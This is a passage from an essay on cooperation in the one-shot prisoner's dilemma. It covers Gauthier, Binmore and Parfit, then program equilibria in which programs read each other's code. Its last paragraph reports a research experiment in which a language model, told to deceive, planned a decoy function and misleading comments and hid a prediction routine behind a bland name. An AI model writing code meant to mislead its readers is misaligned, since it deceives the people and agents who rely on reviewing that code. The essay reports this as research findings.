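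This comparison is rough. The experiment measured predictions of choices, and some of those who cooperated may have been willing to cooperate with anybody. The subjects also expected most people to cooperate, which was sensible because most did. A more suspicious player could insist on stronger evidence before playing dove. She would miss some cooperators, but if the signs were good enough, she would avoid a larger proportion of defectors than of cooperators, and *p*/*q* would rise. So the results leave open whether people could satisfy the condition, but they show that beating chance by a statistically convincing margin is much weaker than satisfying it.

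Frank's theory also helps Gauthier less than it might seem to. If guilt would make Alice play dove when she learned that Bob had played dove, then, as Binmore usually replies, the payoffs in the table aren't hers. Visible guilt could explain a lot of real cooperation without making dove rational for a player who has those payoffs.

### Choosing a character

Binmore's logical objection would stand even if everybody's character were perfectly visible. In *Game Theory*, he imagines that Alice and Bob can each commit themselves to one of two dispositions, which he names after film stars. A player who chooses JOHN, after John Wayne, always plays hawk. One who chooses CLINT, after Clint Eastwood, plays dove if the other player has also chosen CLINT, and hawk otherwise. Each can see what the other has chosen. With the payoffs used here, the result is:

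| | Bob chooses CLINT | Bob chooses JOHN |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice chooses CLINT** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice chooses JOHN** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

CLINT is never worse than JOHN and is better if the other player chooses CLINT, so Binmore agrees that Alice and Bob should both choose it. They will then cooperate. But he says this shows only that CLINT is rational in the Film Star Game, not that dove is rational in the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can make a visible commitment first.

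Gauthier can't escape this by saying that his constrained maximizers are bound by their dispositions. If Alice's disposition makes it impossible for her to play hawk, she no longer has the choice that defines the prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff says explicitly that neither player can do what Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. So Alice must still be able to play hawk when the time comes, and Gauthier must explain why she shouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if she would benefit from ignoring it.

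Some critics go further and accuse Gauthier of contradicting the logic of game theory. The economist Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, cites Binmore as an example and thinks the charge is mistaken. Sugden takes payoffs to record what players prefer in decisions that involve only one rational agent. Payoffs in this sense don't determine what a player will do when she faces another rational agent, so someone can say without contradiction that it is rational to play dove. That seems right, and it fits Lehtinen's criticism of Binmore's appeal to tautology. But it shows only that Gauthier's position is consistent. In the second step of his argument, he still has to give a reason for Alice to take 3 when she could take 4.

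### From useful dispositions to rational acts

Parfit argues that the second step is false, because it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In his main example, two transparent people live on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless the other obeys him. The victim can avoid becoming a slave only by making himself a threat-ignorer, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut. The victim knows that if he acts on his disposition, they will both die.

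Gauthier at first held that if someone acquires a disposition because he reasonably believes it will make his life go better, it is rational to act on it. This implies that the victim should refuse to hand over the coconut, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Under this condition the victim may give up the coconut, because acting on his disposition would get him killed.

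Parfit then supposes that the victim would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better, so the revised principle again implies that he should die for a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the victim would soon be free if he gave in. It is hard to see why having once been saved by a disposition should make it rational for him to die by acting on it.

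Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. This handles the coconut example, but Parfit points out that it endangers the argument for keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps Alice while Bob is deciding whether to trust her. Once he has irrevocably played dove, it may only reduce her payoff from 4 to 3. If nobody will find out and she has no other agreement to negotiate, she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to play hawk.

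Gauthier also argued, in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, that anyone who accepts a policy can't consistently call the acts it requires irrational. David Lewis replied that intending to retaliate against an attack could be rational even if retaliating was not. Parfit supports Lewis by distinguishing an act from the disposition behind it. Alice's visible disposition persuades Bob to play dove. Her playing dove later is a side effect that leaves her worse off than playing hawk would, so the success of the policy doesn't show that the act is rational.

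A case that Parfit takes from the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the difference. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit stipulates that the robber is already convinced, so burning them achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition.

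Gauthier revised his position again in a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten". According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier now held that a person shouldn't carry out an intention if she expects doing so to leave her worse off than if she had never formed it. This separates promises from failed threats. If Alice assures Bob that she will play dove, and he plays dove as a result, keeping her word gives her 3, more than the 2 she would have got without the assurance. Somebody who carries out a ruinous threat after it has failed usually ends up worse off than if he had never made it.

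The new test is an improvement, but it compares 3 with 2 when Alice's choice is between 3 and 4. Gauthier justifies that comparison by saying that people who deliberate this way will have better lives. Parfit's objection to the earlier versions applies here too. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and admitted that those beliefs could be false despite the rewards. If so, Alice may benefit from believing that she ought to keep her word to Bob, but the benefit doesn't make the belief true.

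In his last writings, Gauthier stopped relying on the advantages of a constrained disposition. He called the orthodox theory of rational choice mistaken and proposed to replace it with one based on cooperation and *Pareto-optimality*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In Alice and Bob's table, this is true of every cell except hawk–hawk. Gauthier also wants the players to do better than they would by playing best replies, which leaves only dove–dove.

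Gauthier answers Binmore in his chapter of the 2015 collection. He agrees that playing hawk maximizes a player's expected utility whatever the other player does, and disagrees only with Binmore's conclusion that playing hawk is therefore rational. He no longer needs to deny that the Film Star Game is a different game, because he isn't deriving the rationality of playing dove from a prior choice of character.

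Sugden's interpretation of constrained maximization suggests how Gauthier might defend this position. He compares it to *team reasoning*, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" In his example, two footballers have a 10% chance of scoring if they both go left, an 11% chance if they both go right, and no chance if they split up. Each should go whichever way the other will, so the individual question doesn't tell them which way to choose. If they ask what they should do together, the answer is to go right, because that gives them the best chance of scoring.

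Neither footballer, though, can gain by abandoning the joint plan, whereas Alice can expect to get 4 by playing hawk if she expects Bob to play dove. Team reasoning explains why dove–dove is the best plan for the pair, but a player with Alice's payoffs can agree and still ask why she should carry out her part.

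## Programs that can read each other

People can hide their characters, and Alice can still play hawk after Bob has decided to trust her, but neither has to be true of a computer program. In a *program game*, Alice and Bob each submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs dove or hawk, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

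The economist Preston McAfee worked out a cooperative equilibrium of this kind in an unpublished 1984 paper. J. V. Howard found it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own went to press. Ariel Rubinstein covered it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Howard credits Binmore with the idea of studying players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single number that encodes a whole program. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) also explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. So Binmore can't have reached his view of the one-shot game by overlooking players who can read each other.

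In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) used programs to support Gauthier. His "moral robots" did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games like the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's reply to Gauthier also applies to these robots, because choosing a robot for a tournament is a different problem from choosing between dove and hawk.

### A program that recognizes its copy

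Suppose Alice and Bob can each submit one of three programs. One always plays dove and another always plays hawk. The third, M, plays dove if the other program is an exact copy of M, and hawk otherwise.

| | Bob submits always dove | Bob submits always hawk | Bob submits M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice submits always dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **Alice submits always hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
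| **Alice submits M** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both submit M, each gets 3. If Alice switches to any other program, Bob's M doesn't find a copy of itself, so it plays hawk. She then gets 2 if her program plays hawk and 1 if it plays dove, so (M, M) is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit always hawk, but M never does worse than always hawk and does better against another M.

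Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of each of these two programs, in which every program plays every other once. With the payoffs used here, each copy of always hawk would score 18 and each copy of M would score 22.

M is in effect Binmore's CLINT, and always hawk is his JOHN. But CLINT's rule refers to CLINT, and Mintoff worried that a definition like this would be circular. Howard avoids the circularity with a program that consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the other program begins with the quoted words and then repeats them in quotation marks. Any text that passes this check is identical to the program doing the checking. Howard gives a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Other versions of the game give each program its own source code, though *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust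 Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that programs able to reproduce their own code can achieve the same results without this help.

Howard thought that his program captured Rapoport's argument from likeness, but the reasoning is different. Rapoport's argument removes the cells in which the players choose differently. To see that (M, M) is an equilibrium, Alice has to consider those cells and ask what she would get from another program if Bob still submitted M. Binmore thinks a player should reason this way. Causal decision theorists can accept this reasoning too, because Alice's program is an input to Bob's and so affects his move.

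Programs can cooperate without being alike. Howard points out that two different programs, P and Q, could each play dove against the other but hawk against a copy of itself. So Binmore can't dismiss this kind of cooperation by saying that duplicates are really one player.

Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for program games. The players' programs can specify any pair of strategies, including randomized ones, and punish a player who submits a different program. The pair is then an equilibrium if each player's expected payoff is at least the payoff the other could hold her to, which here is 2. The equilibrium needn't be fair. Alice's program could always play dove while Bob's played dove only 60% of the time, giving her 2.2 and him 3.4. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that players will arrive at it.

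### A program that displays false code

If we add a program F that displays M's code but always plays hawk, M can't distinguish F from a real copy, so it plays dove against both.

| | Bob submits M | Bob submits F |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice submits M** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alice submits F** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the original prisoner's dilemma, with M in place of dove and F in place of hawk. F strictly dominates M, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

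Howard considered a similar problem in biology. A gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them help anyone with a green beard, but a mutant could then grow the beard without helping. He thought his program was safe from such mutants because it checks the other program's code, which corresponds to the gene itself rather than to the beard. His argument holds only if the code a program displays is also the code it runs.

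Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general version of this point. In their terms, a player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes whatever move she likes. If both players have them, the pure-strategy equilibria of the program game produce the same outcomes as those of the original game. Suppose an equilibrium led to dove–dove. Alice could substitute an indistinguishable program that played hawk. Bob's program would receive the same information as before and still play dove, so Alice would raise her payoff to 4. Dove–dove therefore can't be an equilibrium outcome.

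Testing a program from the outside doesn't necessarily solve this. Duclaux and colleagues note that if Bob sees only how Alice's program behaves on a set of test inputs, she can have it behave differently on any other input.

Binmore's logical objection to Gauthier still holds. Cooperation between copies of M is an equilibrium of a game about which program to submit, and a player who could still choose her own move after the programs had run should play hawk. His factual objection is weaker here, because poker players and successful liars are evidence that people are hard to read, but not much evidence about code. In Tennenholtz's version of the game, a shared computer compares the submitted files and then runs those same files, so nobody can submit F. If Alice runs her program on her own machine and only sends Bob a listing, he needs some other way to verify that the listing matches the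 program she runs.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose an inspection exposes F with probability *v*, and M plays hawk whenever F is exposed. F's expected payoff against M is then 4(1 − *v*) + 2*v* = 4 − 2*v*. M gets 3 against its copy, so Alice gains nothing by submitting F if *v* is at least one half. Gauthier's translucency condition gives the same threshold when everybody else is a constrained maximizer and they always recognize each other.

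### Doing without exact copies

Even with honest code, M is fragile. Howard noticed that a program with a few added spaces would no longer match the original, so trivial differences could split a population into groups that cooperate internally and defect against each other. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which doesn't change what the program does.

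One way around this is to have programs reason about what other programs will do. Mihály Bárász and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), study programs that do this by searching for proofs. The simplest plays dove if it can prove that the other program will play dove against it, and hawk otherwise. It isn't obvious what two such programs will do against each other, since each one's move seems to depend on the other's.

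They cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called *Löb's theorem*. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement is provable, then it is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs play dove. If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and play dove, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs play dove, and each program finds a proof. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, but by Critch's version of the theorem, they still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

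If its proof system proves only true statements, such a program never plays dove unless the other program does too, so no opponent can exploit it. Someone who submits always hawk against it gets 2, rather than the 3 each player gets when both play dove. But the program also plays dove against always dove and gets 3, where M would play hawk and get 4.

A program that looks more trusting can do much worse. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that plays dove unless it can prove that the other will play hawk. Swapping "dove" and "hawk" throughout turns this program into the cautious one, and every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. The cautious program never plays dove against hawk, so it plays hawk and gets 4, while the trusting program plays dove and gets 1.

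Proofs may be impractical when the other program is something like a large neural network. A program can instead run it and see what it does. Howard imagined a fast program that has time to work out a slower program's move and then makes the same move. Anyone writing the slower program faces a version of Newcomb's problem and should have it play dove, to get a payoff of 3 rather than 2. Binmore can accept this, because the fast program responds to the slow one's move.

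If two programs both try to simulate each other, however, neither simulation ever finishes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a solution that Oesterheld published in 2019. His program plays dove outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one plays dove outright. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players play dove. If *ε* is 0.01, the chain has 100 programs in it on average. Someone who submits a program that always plays hawk expects 2 + 2*ε*, or 2.02, which is well below the 3 that each player gets when both play dove.

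This design has two problems when there are three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations can grow without limit. If a program instead simulates only one opponent, chosen at random, it can't always tell whom to punish, because a player who plays hawk in the simulation may be punishing somebody else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. They prove that such programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit her to. They also prove that, with only private random numbers, simulation can't support everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. For Alice and Bob, Oesterheld's earlier program is enough to sustain dove–dove.

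### Measured similarity

Programs might also cooperate when they have only partial information about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues study players who can cooperate with similar but not identical opponents. Each player's program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are. Hofstadter's superrational players assume they are alike, whereas in this model changing a program can change the measurement and therefore the opponent's move. By Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, the measurement won't help them cooperate if both players can switch to hawk without affecting it.

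Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information is enough, using eight programs and payoffs ranked in the same order as Alice and Bob's. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. Some signals depended on how similarly two programs behaved, and others on how similar their code was. A program played dove if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with reached a set caution threshold. The researchers then calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

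Cooperation appeared abruptly as the signals became more informative. With caution set at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was hawk–hawk when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 14% for signals based on behaviour and 7% for those based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full information to cooperate. These figures assume one answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. With the other answer, full cooperation still occurred at high levels of information, but there was no single threshold.

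The 7% figure probably depends on having only eight programs to choose from. A player who could write her own might copy a cooperative program and change one word so that it played hawk. Its code would look almost the same, so it would easily pass for the cooperative program if the signal were based on code.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would play dove for ten rounds against an opponent that always played dove. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code.

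In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote both players' programs, which could read each other's code. The programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and then the model rewrote each one after seeing the results and the opponent's code. The researchers repeated this for ten stages in each of ten runs. They told some players simply to maximize their score, and others to do so cooperatively or to use deception where it helped.

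The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they became simpler and relied more on the history of play, often using variants of TIT-FOR-TAT. Binmore would expect this in a repeated game, and it provides little evidence about whether reading code produces cooperation in a game played once.

In a smaller experiment, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate if they found each other's code similar. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs played dove in 85.5% of their moves. After a round where both played dove, both did so again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested starting with dove and using TIT-FOR-TAT if the code was hard to assess, and two programs that did only this would cooperate without comparing any code. Because DeepSeek-V3 wrote every program, the experiment also can't show whether having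 the same author made a difference.

Unlike F, one of Kimi-K2's deceptive players displayed the code it actually ran, but that code could still mislead. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the model planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move while appearing to follow a simple rule. The plan included a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program had neither, though it hid the prediction behind a bland function name. An opponent could have found out what the program did by running it, but might have missed the trick by skimming the code.
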